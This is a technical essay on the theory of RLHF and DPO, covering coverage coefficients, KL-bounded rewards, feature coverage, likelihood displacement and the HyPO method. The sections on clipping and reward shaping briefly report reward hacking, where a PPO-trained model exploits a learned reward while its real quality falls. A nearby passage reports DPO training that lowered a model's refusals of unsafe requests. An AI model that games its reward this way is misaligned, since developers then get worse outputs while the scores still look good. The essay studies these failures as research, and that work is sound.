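Because $\hat\pi$ maximizes the learned objective, the proof is the same as for DPO up to the change of measure, which introduces the density ratios of $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$. Lemma 4.1 puts $\hat\pi$ within the radius, so $C_{\text{loc}}$ bounds its ratio. The same argument with the true reward puts $\pi^*$ within the radius too, as long as the true rewards also lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. (Song and colleagues don't state this last condition. If the true rewards have a larger bound $R$, the radius has to be $2R/\beta$.) The result is

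$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\sqrt2\;C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt\varepsilon.$$

In the three-response example where DPO fails, the reference policy gives C probability 0 and the other two responses 0.5 each, so the global coefficient is infinite. But any policy with finite reverse KL must also give C probability 0, so its density ratio is at most 1/0.5 = 2. With an error of 0.01, RLHF is therefore within 0.28 of the optimum, while a DPO policy with the same error can have a value of minus infinity.

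Under Theorem 4.2, the number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of $\delta$ grows like $C_{\text{loc}}^2/\delta^2$. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) improves the rate to order $C_{\text{loc}}/(\beta\delta)$ samples under the same coverage condition at the same radius. The coefficient still multiplies the whole expression, and the paper leaves open whether it could instead appear in a separate added term that does not depend on $\delta$.

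### How large the local coefficient can be

The local coefficient can still be enormous at this radius. Suppose a policy gives some response a probability of 0.01, the reference policy gives it $e^{-1000}$, and the two policies otherwise agree up to rescaling. The reverse KL is

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{e^{-1000}}+0.99\log 0.99\approx9.95-0.01\approx9.9,$$

which is well inside the limit of 20. The density ratio is $0.01\,e^{1000}$, or about $10^{432}$. Nor is $e^{-1000}$ an exotic probability for a language model. A 1,000-token response has that probability if each token has a probability of 37%. The same caveat applies in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), which reuses the local condition for a different training method.

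The same calculation shows how little the local condition can gain over the global one. Let $q$ be the smallest reference probability of any response, so that $C_{\text{glo}}=1/q$. A policy can give that response a probability of $\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}/\log(1/q)$ and still have a reverse KL of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}$. Hence, for any radius up to $\log C_{\text{glo}}$,

$$C_{\text{loc}}\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}}{\log C_{\text{glo}}}\;C_{\text{glo}}.$$

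For the 53-token answers whose global coefficient is at least $10^{249}$, the local coefficient at a radius of 20 is at least $4\times10^{247}$. When the reference policy gives every response some probability, as a softmax model does, the two coefficients differ only by a logarithmic factor. The gap can be infinite only when some reference probabilities are zero.

RLHF has a better protection than the KL ball if it finds the exact optimum. The optimum's density ratio is $e^{\hat r/\beta}/Z(x)$. The numerator is at most $e^{R'/\beta}$ and $Z(x)$ is at least $e^{-R'/\beta}$, so

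$$\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le e^{2R'/\beta}.$$

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) build their analysis in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* on this property, which they think earlier work largely overlooked. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is $e^{20}$, or about $5\times10^8$, regardless of how many responses there are or how rare some of them are. RLHF could raise the response with reference probability $e^{-1000}$ to at most $e^{-980}$, so the policy that gives it 1% of the time can't be an exact optimum.

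This limit can replace $C_{\text{loc}}$ in the theorem, but the guarantee is still weak when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=0.1$, even the sharper bound, which contains the square root of the coefficient, is $2e^{10}\sqrt\varepsilon$. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, the in-distribution error must be about $5\times10^{-12}$ or less. At $\beta=1$ the bound is $2e\sqrt\varepsilon$, and an error of 0.01 gives a shortfall of at most about 0.54.

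### Whether the comparison is fair

Theorem 4.2 makes two assumptions that favor RLHF. The first is that RLHF optimizes its learned reward exactly. A DPO policy is automatically optimal for its own implicit reward, but RLHF has to search for the optimum, and PPO finds it only approximately. If the resulting policy falls short of the optimum by some amount on the learned objective, the bound grows by that amount. The density ratio can also exceed its limit of $e^{2R'/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy that gives the very rare response 1% of the time incurs a penalty of about 1, so it can still outscore the reference policy if it gains enough learned reward elsewhere.

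The bounded reward is the larger advantage, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF fails on the DPO example without a bounded reward. If the learned reward of C goes to infinity, RLHF always outputs C. The table uses the version of the example where C has a reference probability of $10^{-20}$ and a true reward of zero, with $\beta=1$. An optimal policy has a value of 0.

| | Reward assigned to C | Probability of C | Regularized value |
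|---|---|---|---|
| DPO policy with implicit rewards of A and B 0.1 too low | 43.7 | 0.095 | −4.1 |
| RLHF, reward model exact on A and B | 50 | 0.98 | −45 |
| RLHF, same reward model capped at 1 | 1 | $3\times10^{-20}$ | 0.0 |
| RLHF on the DPO policy's implicit reward, capped at 1 | 1 | $3\times10^{-20}$ | 0.0 |

With the uncapped reward model, RLHF does far worse than DPO, even though the reward model's in-distribution error is only $2.5\times10^{-17}$. This does not require a reward as large as 50, because the effect depends on the ratio of reward to $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, a learned reward of 5 is enough to give C a probability of 64%.

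Song and colleagues defend the assumption that the reward model is bounded by arguing that a neural network with unbounded outputs is unrealistic and that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards during RLHF. A policy class, however, has no natural property that would bound DPO's implicit reward at every response.

A cap on a reward model applies to every response, whether or not it appears in the data, while a cap on a policy's density ratio constrains a whole distribution, whose probabilities must still sum to one.

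The argument from routine practice is weaker. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO implementations for RLHF standardize rewards by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the mean and standard deviation are fixed, this has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by the standard deviation, and an extreme reward remains extreme. Standardizing within a batch of $n$ responses limits the reward's magnitude to $\sqrt{n-1}$, but that is about 23 for a batch of 512. The reward function also then changes from batch to batch, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed one.

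Clipping bounds the reward, but someone has to choose the bound. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that a good clipping bound is hard to find in a limited number of trials because the reward model and human evaluators disagree. It recommends using a loose bound together with other constraints on the policy.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these treatments in PPO training of Gemma2-2B, a small open-weight model. Without treatment, the learned reward kept rising while the model's win rate against the supervised model it started from fell. Lowering a fixed ceiling on the reward reduced the problem, and so did raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1, as Lemma 4.1 would suggest.

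Neither standardizing the rewards nor clipping them to within one standard deviation of the running mean prevented the decline. After one epoch, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 0.03% with standardization and 0% with clipping, where 50% would mean no change from the starting model. Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum gave 67%, and the method Fu and colleagues propose gave 71%. Their method subtracts the reward of a reference response and applies a sigmoid, so every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the limit on reverse KL is at most $1/\beta$.

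The failure of clipping doesn't contradict the theorem. The clipping range moved with the running mean, so its upper limit could presumably rise with the policy's scores, and Fu and colleagues measured win rates instead of regularized value. But the failure does show that the usual treatments can leave a reward model easy to exploit, even when they technically bound its output.

### What the bound, the sampling and the reward model contribute

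The separation between the two theorems comes from the bound. If DPO's implicit reward also stayed between $-R'$ and $R'$ at every response, its policy would satisfy Lemma 4.1 and have the same guarantee as RLHF. Conversely, RLHF loses its advantage if its reward class is as unrestricted as DPO's. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that, with exact optimization and a policy class that contains the solutions, the two methods have the same set of optima whenever the reward class matches the class of implicit rewards. This holds whatever the coverage and however many comparisons there are. (Three of the paper's authors also worked on the coverage theorems.)

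The last row of the table shows the same effect without a separate reward model. It gives the RLHF optimum for the bad DPO policy's implicit reward, capped at 1. Capping removes the excessive reward for C. The errors on A and B are equal, so they cancel when the probabilities are rescaled, and the policy returns to (0.75, 0.25) on A and B.

Lemma 4.1 and Theorem 4.2 concern the maximizer of an objective, however an algorithm finds it, so their proofs don't involve fresh sampling. Finding the maximizer takes a few lines of arithmetic with three responses, but with $10^{249}$, RLHF has to rely on samples from the current policy. As Swamy and colleagues stress, those samples carry no new information about human preferences, because their labels come from a reward model trained on the original comparisons. Sampling is thus a way of enforcing the KL limit. Song and colleagues also prove the guarantee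 for a version of DPO restricted to policies within the limit. This version has no separate reward model but needs fresh samples in practice.

A separate reward model makes it easy for the developer to impose the cap. It may also generalize better than an implicit reward, an advantage that neither theorem covers. Swamy and colleagues tested this on summarization with Pythia models. They trained a reward model and an offline DPO policy on the same comparisons from the same starting checkpoint. For the online version, they sampled 25 responses per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Online DPO outperformed offline DPO, although both used the same loss and the same kind of regularization. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed its win rate, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples help merely by making optimization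 easier.

The separate reward model also predicted held-out preferences more accurately than implicit rewards did. Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so the first stage of RLHF finds a simple reward function and the second stage only has to consider policies that are optimal for such functions. They accept that coverage and regularization contribute to the gap between online and offline training, but don't accept that these factors explain all of it. They also cite Song and colleagues' own result that adding a reverse-KL penalty to DPO doesn't fully close the gap.

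### The conjecture about single-policy coverage

Theorem 4.2 still requires coverage of every policy within the KL limit. Requiring coverage of only $\pi^*$ would make the result much stronger. The obstacle in the proof is the reward error under $\hat\pi$, because a learned reward that is too high for a rare response makes the policy more likely to produce that response.

A bounded reward doesn't prevent this. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and $R'=1$, and one response has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, a true reward of −1 and a learned reward of 1. Every other response has a true and learned reward of zero. The in-distribution error is 0.0004. The optimal policy is nearly the same as the reference policy, with a largest density ratio of 1.0001, so its coverage is almost perfect. RLHF multiplies the weight of the bad response by $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$, and the resulting policy produces it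 69% of the time. The reverse KL is 5.7, within the limit of 20, but the regularized value is about −1.26, compared with zero for the optimum. A guarantee based on the coverage of $\pi^*$ alone would limit the shortfall to a small multiple of $\sqrt{0.0004}=0.02$.

Pessimism would avoid the bad response because the data contain so little information about it. Zhan and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm has a single-policy guarantee but is hard to compute. For plain RLHF, Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for any meaningful guarantee, because a policy with bounded reverse KL can still have an exponentially large density ratio. Huang and colleagues likewise state that, for raw reward, methods without pessimism typically need all-policy coverage. Song and colleagues do not prove their conjecture, and they leave open whether local coverage is necessary.

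The example works only because the bad response isn't too rare. If its reference probability were $10^{-8}$, the same overestimate would raise it to just 0.02%. For more common responses, a large enough dataset would correct the error. Later work by Wu and colleagues makes this precise by proving a guarantee for plain RLHF with rewards between 0 and 1, where the number of comparisons includes a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) notes that pessimistic methods reduce the dependence on $1/\beta$ to a polynomial. At $\beta=0.1$ the exponential factor is about 500 million, so whether the conjecture holds depends partly on whether such a guarantee counts as meaningful.

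## Coverage when responses share features

A density ratio measures coverage of each response separately, so data about one response don't count toward any other. But language models generalize between responses. If people keep preferring polite answers, a reward model trained on their choices will probably score unseen polite answers higher too. Theorists usually study this generalization with a linear model, in which a dataset can cover responses that it doesn't contain.

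### Covering features instead of responses

Suppose each response $y$ has a known feature vector $\phi(y)$ of $d$ numbers, and the true reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, $r^*(y)=w\cdot\phi(y)$, with unknown weights $w$. The learner then has to estimate only $d$ weights, however many responses there are. For a language model, Zhu and colleagues take the features from the pretrained network with its last layer removed.

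Let $\mu$ be the distribution of responses in the data, which here need not be the reference policy. The (uncentered) covariance matrix of the data is

$$\Sigma_\mu=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\phi(y)\phi(y)^\top\big].$$

If the learned reward is also linear, its error on a response is $u\cdot\phi(y)$ for some vector $u$, and its in-distribution error is $u^\top\Sigma_\mu u$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

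$$\big(u\cdot\phi(y)\big)^2\le\big[\phi(y)^\top\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\phi(y)\big]\;u^\top\Sigma_\mu u.$$

The factor in square brackets is the squared norm of the response, and it takes the place of the earlier density ratio. Song and colleagues use "feature coverage" to mean that the average squared norm is bounded under every policy.

The old condition is the special case in which responses have nothing in common. Each response $y$ then has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others, and its squared norm is $1/\mu(y)$, the density ratio of a policy that always gives $y$. The squared norm can be far smaller when responses share features. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical theorem on the design of experiments, which guarantees that under some data distribution every response's squared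 norm is at most $d$. With 16 features, the coefficient can be as low as 16, even if there are $10^{249}$ responses.

### Three responses on a line

Song and colleagues' Example 6.1 has three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3, but the data contain only the first two. If these are equally common in the data,

$$\Sigma_\mu=\begin{pmatrix}5/8&1/8\\1/8&1/8\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_\mu^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-2&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

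The unseen response $y_3$ has a squared norm of 10, although its density ratio relative to the data is infinite. Its features are twice those of $y_2$ minus those of $y_1$, so the same combination gives its reward and its reward error. If the learned reward is 0.02 too low for $y_1$ and 0.04 too high for $y_2$, it is 0.1 too high for $y_3$. The squared error there is 0.01, ten times the in-distribution error of 0.001.

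The table uses reward weights of (1, 10), although Song and colleagues print them as (10, 1). The printed order would make $y_3$ the worst response, so DPO would correctly make it less likely, but they describe it becoming more likely. Swapping the weights gives the behavior they describe.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | (0, 1) |
| Squared norm | 2 | 2 | 10 |
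| True reward, weights (1, 10) | 1 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Reference policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Optimal policy, $\beta=1$ | 0.0001 | 0.011 | 0.989 |

With enough comparisons of $y_1$ and $y_2$, DPO finds this optimal policy. The policies in the example are softmax functions of the same features, $\pi(y)\propto\exp(w_\pi\cdot\phi(y))$. The features change by the same amount from $y_1$ to $y_2$ as from $y_2$ to $y_3$, so the probability must change by the same factor in both steps. The comparisons determine that factor, so the loss has only one minimizer. In the earlier example where DPO fails, the loss had many minimizers because nothing tied the probability of C to those of A and B.

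People prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ in 98.9% of comparisons, yet the probability of $y_2$ falls from 33% to 1%. Changing $\beta$ wouldn't prevent a fall, because if each step multiplies the probability by $s$, then $y_2$ has probability $1/(1/s+1+s)$, which is below 1/3 unless $s=1$.

### What comparisons can determine

The bound above assumes that the learned reward is accurate on the data, but comparisons only give information about reward differences. In a linear model these depend on $\phi(y^+)-\phi(y^-)$, so a feature that is equal in both responses has no effect on which one wins. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the covariance of the differences,

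$$\Sigma_D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\phi(y_i^+)-\phi(y_i^-)\big)\big(\phi(y_i^+)-\phi(y_i^-)\big)^\top.$$

They illustrate this with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them provides no information about the weight of the first feature, so the vector (1, 1) on its own isn't covered at all. But the learner only needs to know how much better one action is than the other, and the difference (0, 1) is covered. Similarly, in Example 6.1, $\Sigma_D$ has no inverse, but $y_3-y_2$ points in the same direction as $y_2-y_1$ in feature space. The squared norm of that difference is 1, so the comparisons determine the reward difference between $y_3$ and $y_2$ as precisely as the one between $y_2$ and $y_1$.

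Feature coverage in Song and colleagues' sense doesn't always guarantee this. Suppose the data contain responses with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), equally often, and an unseen response has features (1, 1). Its squared norm under $\Sigma_\mu$ is only 4. But adding the same number to both weights raises the unseen response's reward twice as much as the others' and leaves every comparison in the data unchanged, so we can't tell from the comparisons whether the unseen response is better or worse. Example 6.1 avoids the problem because each response's features add to one, so the same change would raise all three rewards equally.

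Zhu and colleagues' guarantee uses the right matrix. If the comparisons cover all the relevant directions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected reward of their pessimistic policy falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\Big\|\Sigma_D^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))]-v\big)\Big\|.$$

Here $C$ is a universal constant, and $\gamma$ becomes small when rewards can be so far apart that one response nearly always wins. The vector $v$ is a fixed reference point, for which the paper recommends the most common feature vector in the data. The number of responses doesn't appear in the bound, and the last factor concerns only the average features of the optimal policy. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this dependence on $d$, $n$ and the coverage factor by more than a constant.

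When responses are unrelated, the same theory gives a simple test for coverage. Each response is a dot, and a line joins any two that someone has compared. If the lines connect all the dots, enough comparisons will determine every reward difference. A response that appears in no comparison is an isolated dot, so the data contain no information about its reward.

### Coefficients below the density ratio

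Other recent work measures coverage through features too. Kim, Yun and colleagues use the centered covariance,

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(\phi(y)-\bar\phi_\pi\big)\big(\phi(y)-\bar\phi_\pi\big)^\top\Big],$$

where $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the policy's average feature vector and a further average runs over prompts. Centering suits comparisons, because the difference between two independent responses from $\pi$ has covariance $2V(\pi)$. Their coefficient is the smallest number $C$ such that, in every feature direction, the target policy's variance is at most $C$ times the variance in the data. It is never larger than the largest density ratio.

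In Example 6.1 the coefficient is at most 4 for any policy, since the variance along the line is 1/16 in the data and can't exceed 1/4. Small values can be misleading. A policy that always gives $y_3$ has no variance, so its coefficient is zero, even though the data never contain $y_3$. Kim, Yun and colleagues exclude such targets by assuming that the optimal policy varies by some minimum amount in every direction.

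They also consider the largest coefficient over all policies whose weights are within a distance $r$ of the optimum, which is at most $e^{2r}$. It may grow only polynomially when responses share features, but they prove that it can be exponential when responses are unrelated.

Jiang and Xie describe an even weaker coverage requirement when the goal is only to estimate a policy's expected reward. The data then have to cover just the policy's average feature vector, because errors on different responses can cancel. For a policy that splits evenly between $y_1$ and $y_3$, the average of the squared norms is 6. The average feature vector is (½, ½), the same as $y_2$'s, and its squared norm is 2.

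All these results assume that the true reward is linear in known, fixed features. A network's features change during training, and nobody can check beforehand that the reward is linear in them. If the reward isn't linear in the features, a small coverage coefficient guarantees nothing about responses outside the data.

### Two simulations

Song and colleagues tested both situations with small simulated problems. In one, 100 responses had 16 features each. Ninety-nine of the feature vectors were random, with entries whose absolute values added to one, and the last was (1, 0, …, 0). In the true reward, the first feature had a weight of 5 and every other feature had a random weight between −2 and 2, so the last response was the best. The training data were 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, whose features spanned all 16 dimensions.

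The researchers trained one policy with DPO and another by fitting a reward model and then optimizing the regularized value. Both methods made the best response more likely, although it never appeared in the data. Both also lowered the average log probability of a sample of preferred responses, so this drop isn't specific to DPO and can occur while the policy improves.

The other simulation is the earlier one with 500 unrelated responses, where DPO made the uncovered half more likely on average without any information about their rewards. Whether the uncovered responses gain or lose probability depends on details of the setup. If each response has its own softmax score, plain gradient descent from a uniform policy spreads the covered scores apart but keeps their sum fixed. This increases the sum of their exponentials, so the uncovered responses would lose probability. The policy formula in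 the paper has no exponential. That may be only a misprint, but a policy of that form would produce the reported rise if training took small steps.

### When preferred responses lose probability

DPO tends to make both preferred and rejected responses less likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on this tendency. Example 6.1 gives a harmless reason for it. If the best response is outside the data, probability has to move to it from the responses in the data.

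In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the probability of preferred responses. They consider it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To find out when each happens, they trained three language models with DPO on a single prompt that asked the model to agree or disagree in one token. The drops below are the largest during training, averaged over ten runs.

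When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained the most probability were other spellings of "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most. Each experiment used one prompt and one-token responses, so interference between training examples and response length can't explain the drops.

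The linear model may explain why this happens. A language model scores each next token by taking the dot product of the model's hidden state and a vector for that token. For one-token responses, these vectors act as the features. A gradient step moves the hidden state along the difference between the preferred token's vector and the rejected token's, so any component the two vectors share cancels.

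Suppose a single feature runs from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Raising the log odds of "No" over "Never" by 1 requires increasing the feature's weight by 2. After rescaling, "Yes" has a probability of 0.87 and "No" has 0.13. As in Example 6.1, DPO has moved probability past the preferred response in the direction from "Never" to "No". The reward kept rising in that direction in Example 6.1, but here it is highest at "No", and comparisons between "No" and "Never" can't reveal that.

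For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's hidden states. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected response, the score is $H^+\!\cdot H^--\|H^+\|^2$. Pairs with high scores contributed most to the fall in the preferred response's probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the high-scoring pairs from the data prevented the drop.

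*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) attributes part of the problem to training dynamics. It cites work on gradient entanglement, in which the updates for the preferred and rejected responses interfere, and on a squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of rejected responses concentrates probability on outputs the model already favors. Neither effect depends on whether the data cover the responses that gain probability.

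A large fall in a response's probability can also come from very few tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities before and after DPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most log ratios were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10. A single token with a log ratio of −10 makes the response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the model would still write something very similar. Im and colleagues suggest that this explains how DPO can improve a model's answers while making the preferred training responses less likely.

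They also add a penalty that keeps each pair's total probability, adjusted for length, near its starting value. This reduced the fall, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks. But such a penalty can block useful generalization. In Example 6.1, keeping the total probability of $y_1$ and $y_2$ at exactly two thirds would hold the best response at one third, and only the reference policy in the class satisfies this constraint.

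## Hybrid preference optimization: DPO with a KL penalty on fresh samples

RLHF's guarantee depends on a limit on the reverse KL, which follows from a bounded reward model. DPO has no separate reward model to bound, but one can limit the reverse KL of its policies directly. Song and colleagues based hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) on this idea. HyPO trains on the stored comparisons with the DPO loss and penalizes the reverse KL, which it estimates from responses sampled from the current policy.

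### From a filter to a penalty

Suppose we could filter out, before training, every policy whose reverse KL exceeds $2R'/\beta$, which is RLHF's bound when its learned rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The optimal policy would remain as long as the true rewards lie in the same range. DPO would then choose from the remaining policies. If $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the chosen policy's implicit reward differences on the data, the shortfall is at most $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt\varepsilon$ up to a constant (Theorem F.1), as for RLHF. The proof is also the same, except that the bound on the reverse KL comes from the filter.

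However, the filter is a weaker protection than a bounded reward model. The exact RLHF optimum has no density ratio above $e^{2R'/\beta}$, whereas a filtered DPO policy only has to stay within the KL limit, which still allows enormous density ratios. In the three-response example with a reference probability of $10^{-20}$ for C, a true reward of zero for C, and $\beta=R'=1$, the limit is 2 nats. A policy that gives C a probability of 4.4% and divides the rest between A and B in the correct ratio of 3 to 1 passes the filter, and its reward differences on the data are essentially exact. Its regularized value is about −1.9, which is better than the unfiltered DPO policy's −4.1 but worse than the 0.0 that RLHF reached with a capped reward.

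Nobody can check every policy that a network can represent, so Song and colleagues restate the filter as a constrained problem: minimize the DPO loss subject to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le 2R'/\beta$. They then replace the constraint with a penalty,

$$\min_\pi\; L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and treat $\lambda$ as a setting to tune, because in practice $R'$ is unknown. They call the two problems equivalent by the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard optimality conditions for constrained problems. But the DPO loss isn't convex in the policy's probabilities. In that case the conditions normally say only that a solution of the constrained problem is a stationary point of the penalized one for some $\lambda$. They don't say that minimizing with a particular $\lambda$ keeps the policy within the limit.

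We can work out what a given $\lambda$ does ensure. The reference policy has a DPO loss of $\log 2$ and a reverse KL of zero, and no policy has a negative loss. The exact minimizer must score at least as well as the reference policy, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{\log 2}{\lambda}.$$

Song and colleagues used $\lambda=0.0001$ for summarization, which gives a KL limit of about 6,900 nats. With their $\beta$ of 0.05 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit in the theorem would be 40 nats. For this argument to guarantee that limit, $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.017, roughly 170 times the value they used.

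The penalty can still work much better than this worst case. In the three-response example, many policies have the same DPO loss. Among these, any positive $\lambda$ favors the policy with the lowest reverse KL, which gives C a probability of about $10^{-20}$. In this respect, the exact penalized solution is safer than the filter, which let through a policy that gives C a probability of 4.4%.

A large $\lambda$ moves the policy away from the optimum even when coverage is perfect. The DPO loss is already derived from a KL-regularized objective, so the extra penalty counts the KL twice. With $\lambda=1$ in the example, the minimizer gives A a probability of 0.63 instead of the optimal 0.75. With $\lambda=0.0001$, the probability differs from the optimum by only about 0.00002.

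### One training step

Each step of HyPO combines two batches:

1. Draw stored comparisons and compute the DPO loss on them.
2. Draw prompts from the same dataset and sample responses to them from the current policy. Nobody labels these responses.
3. Compute the log density ratio of each sampled response, using its probabilities under the current policy and the reference policy.
4. Change the parameters to reduce the DPO loss plus $\lambda$ times the estimated reverse KL.

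The gradient in the last step takes some care, because the parameters $\theta$ affect both the log ratio and the chance of sampling each response. For one prompt, the reverse KL is $\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\log\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$. The product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

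The second term is zero because it is the gradient of the total probability, which is always one. Averaging the log ratios of the samples and letting software differentiate the result would leave only this term, so the penalty would have no effect on average.

HyPO gets the first term by differentiating

$$\log\pi_\theta(y)\cdot\mathrm{sg}\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

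instead, where sg, for "stop gradient", tells the software to treat the expression in brackets as a constant. A step against this gradient makes a response less likely in proportion to how far the policy has raised its log probability above the reference policy's. Developers commonly use the same device for the KL term in RLHF.

To reduce noise, Song and colleagues sample two responses per prompt and use each as a baseline for the other, a method called REINFORCE leave-one-out. If the log ratios are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the estimated gradient is

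$$\tfrac12\,(k_1-k_2)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2)\big).$$

This has the same form as the gradient for a preference pair, with the response that has drifted less in place of the preferred one.

In the summarization runs, the penalty was weak compared with the DPO loss. The penalty gives a pair whose log ratios differ by 20 nats a weight of 0.001, while a new preference pair starts with a weight of 0.025 in the DPO gradient. A weak penalty may be enough because the DPO loss does little to oppose it in directions that the comparisons don't determine.

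Sampling can miss rare failures, though. Suppose the policy gives a response a probability of 0.001 and the reference policy gives it $e^{-1000}$. The response adds about 1 nat to the reverse KL, but it appears on average only once in a thousand samples, and its log ratio is then about 993. The sampled penalty is therefore correct on average but very noisy in any one step.

### What HyPO costs and saves

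HyPO needs no new preference labels. Like DPO, it uses only the policy and the reference policy during training. It doesn't need the reward model that PPO normally uses, or the value network, which predicts the reward a partial response will eventually earn.

HyPO takes longer to train than DPO because it has to generate text. On four GPUs, one summarization run took 1 to 2 hours with DPO and 4 to 5 hours with HyPO. On eight GPUs, training the chat model took 3 hours with DPO and 18 hours with HyPO. Song and colleagues describe HyPO as preserving DPO's computational and memory efficiency. This is fair for memory but not for computation, since the chat model took six times as long to train.

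Theorem F.1 applies to an accurate solution of the constrained problem, so it doesn't cover a training run with a tuned $\lambda$, two samples per prompt and no check on the final reverse KL.

### Summarization results

Song and colleagues ran their main 2024 experiment on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, using Pythia language models with 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model for one epoch (one pass through the data) on human-written summaries, then trained it with either DPO or HyPO for one epoch on about 93,000 comparisons. Both methods used $\beta=0.05$ and trained low-rank adapters (small add-on matrices) instead of the full network. Summaries could be at most 53 tokens long. GPT-4 judged 600 validation examples, and the team computed the reverse KL on the full validation set. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

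The first two result columns below are the averages from these runs. The last two come from *REBEL* (2024), which introduced another reinforcement learning method and compared it with DPO and PPO on the same task. Song and colleagues mostly followed its setup and used its PPO results for comparison.

| | DPO (HyPO's baseline) | HyPO | DPO (PPO's baseline) | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% | 42.7% | 51.7% |
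| Pythia 1.4B, reverse KL | 44.9 | 27.1 | 29.6 | 29.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B, win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% | 53.7% | 67.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, reverse KL | 69.0 | 49.0 | 64.3 | 27.2 |

HyPO reduced the reverse KL by 40% on the smaller model and 29% on the larger one. These differences are many times the variation between seeds. The win rate rose by 4.3 points on the smaller model, but this gain is less certain because the standard deviation across seeds was about 2.5 points for each method. On the larger model, the win rate rose by 6.1 points, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 1.9.

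The experiment with the larger model also follows the theory only loosely. The reward model gave HyPO's summaries an average score of 2.51, so any valid bound $R'$ on its output must be at least that large. With $\beta=0.05$, the limit $2R'/\beta$ is then at least 100 nats, though shifting the scores toward zero could lower it. Even the DPO policy's reverse KL, 69 nats, was well below this limit, so the theorem's filter would have removed neither policy. HyPO's improvement must come from a lower reverse KL within the limit, which the theorem doesn't address.

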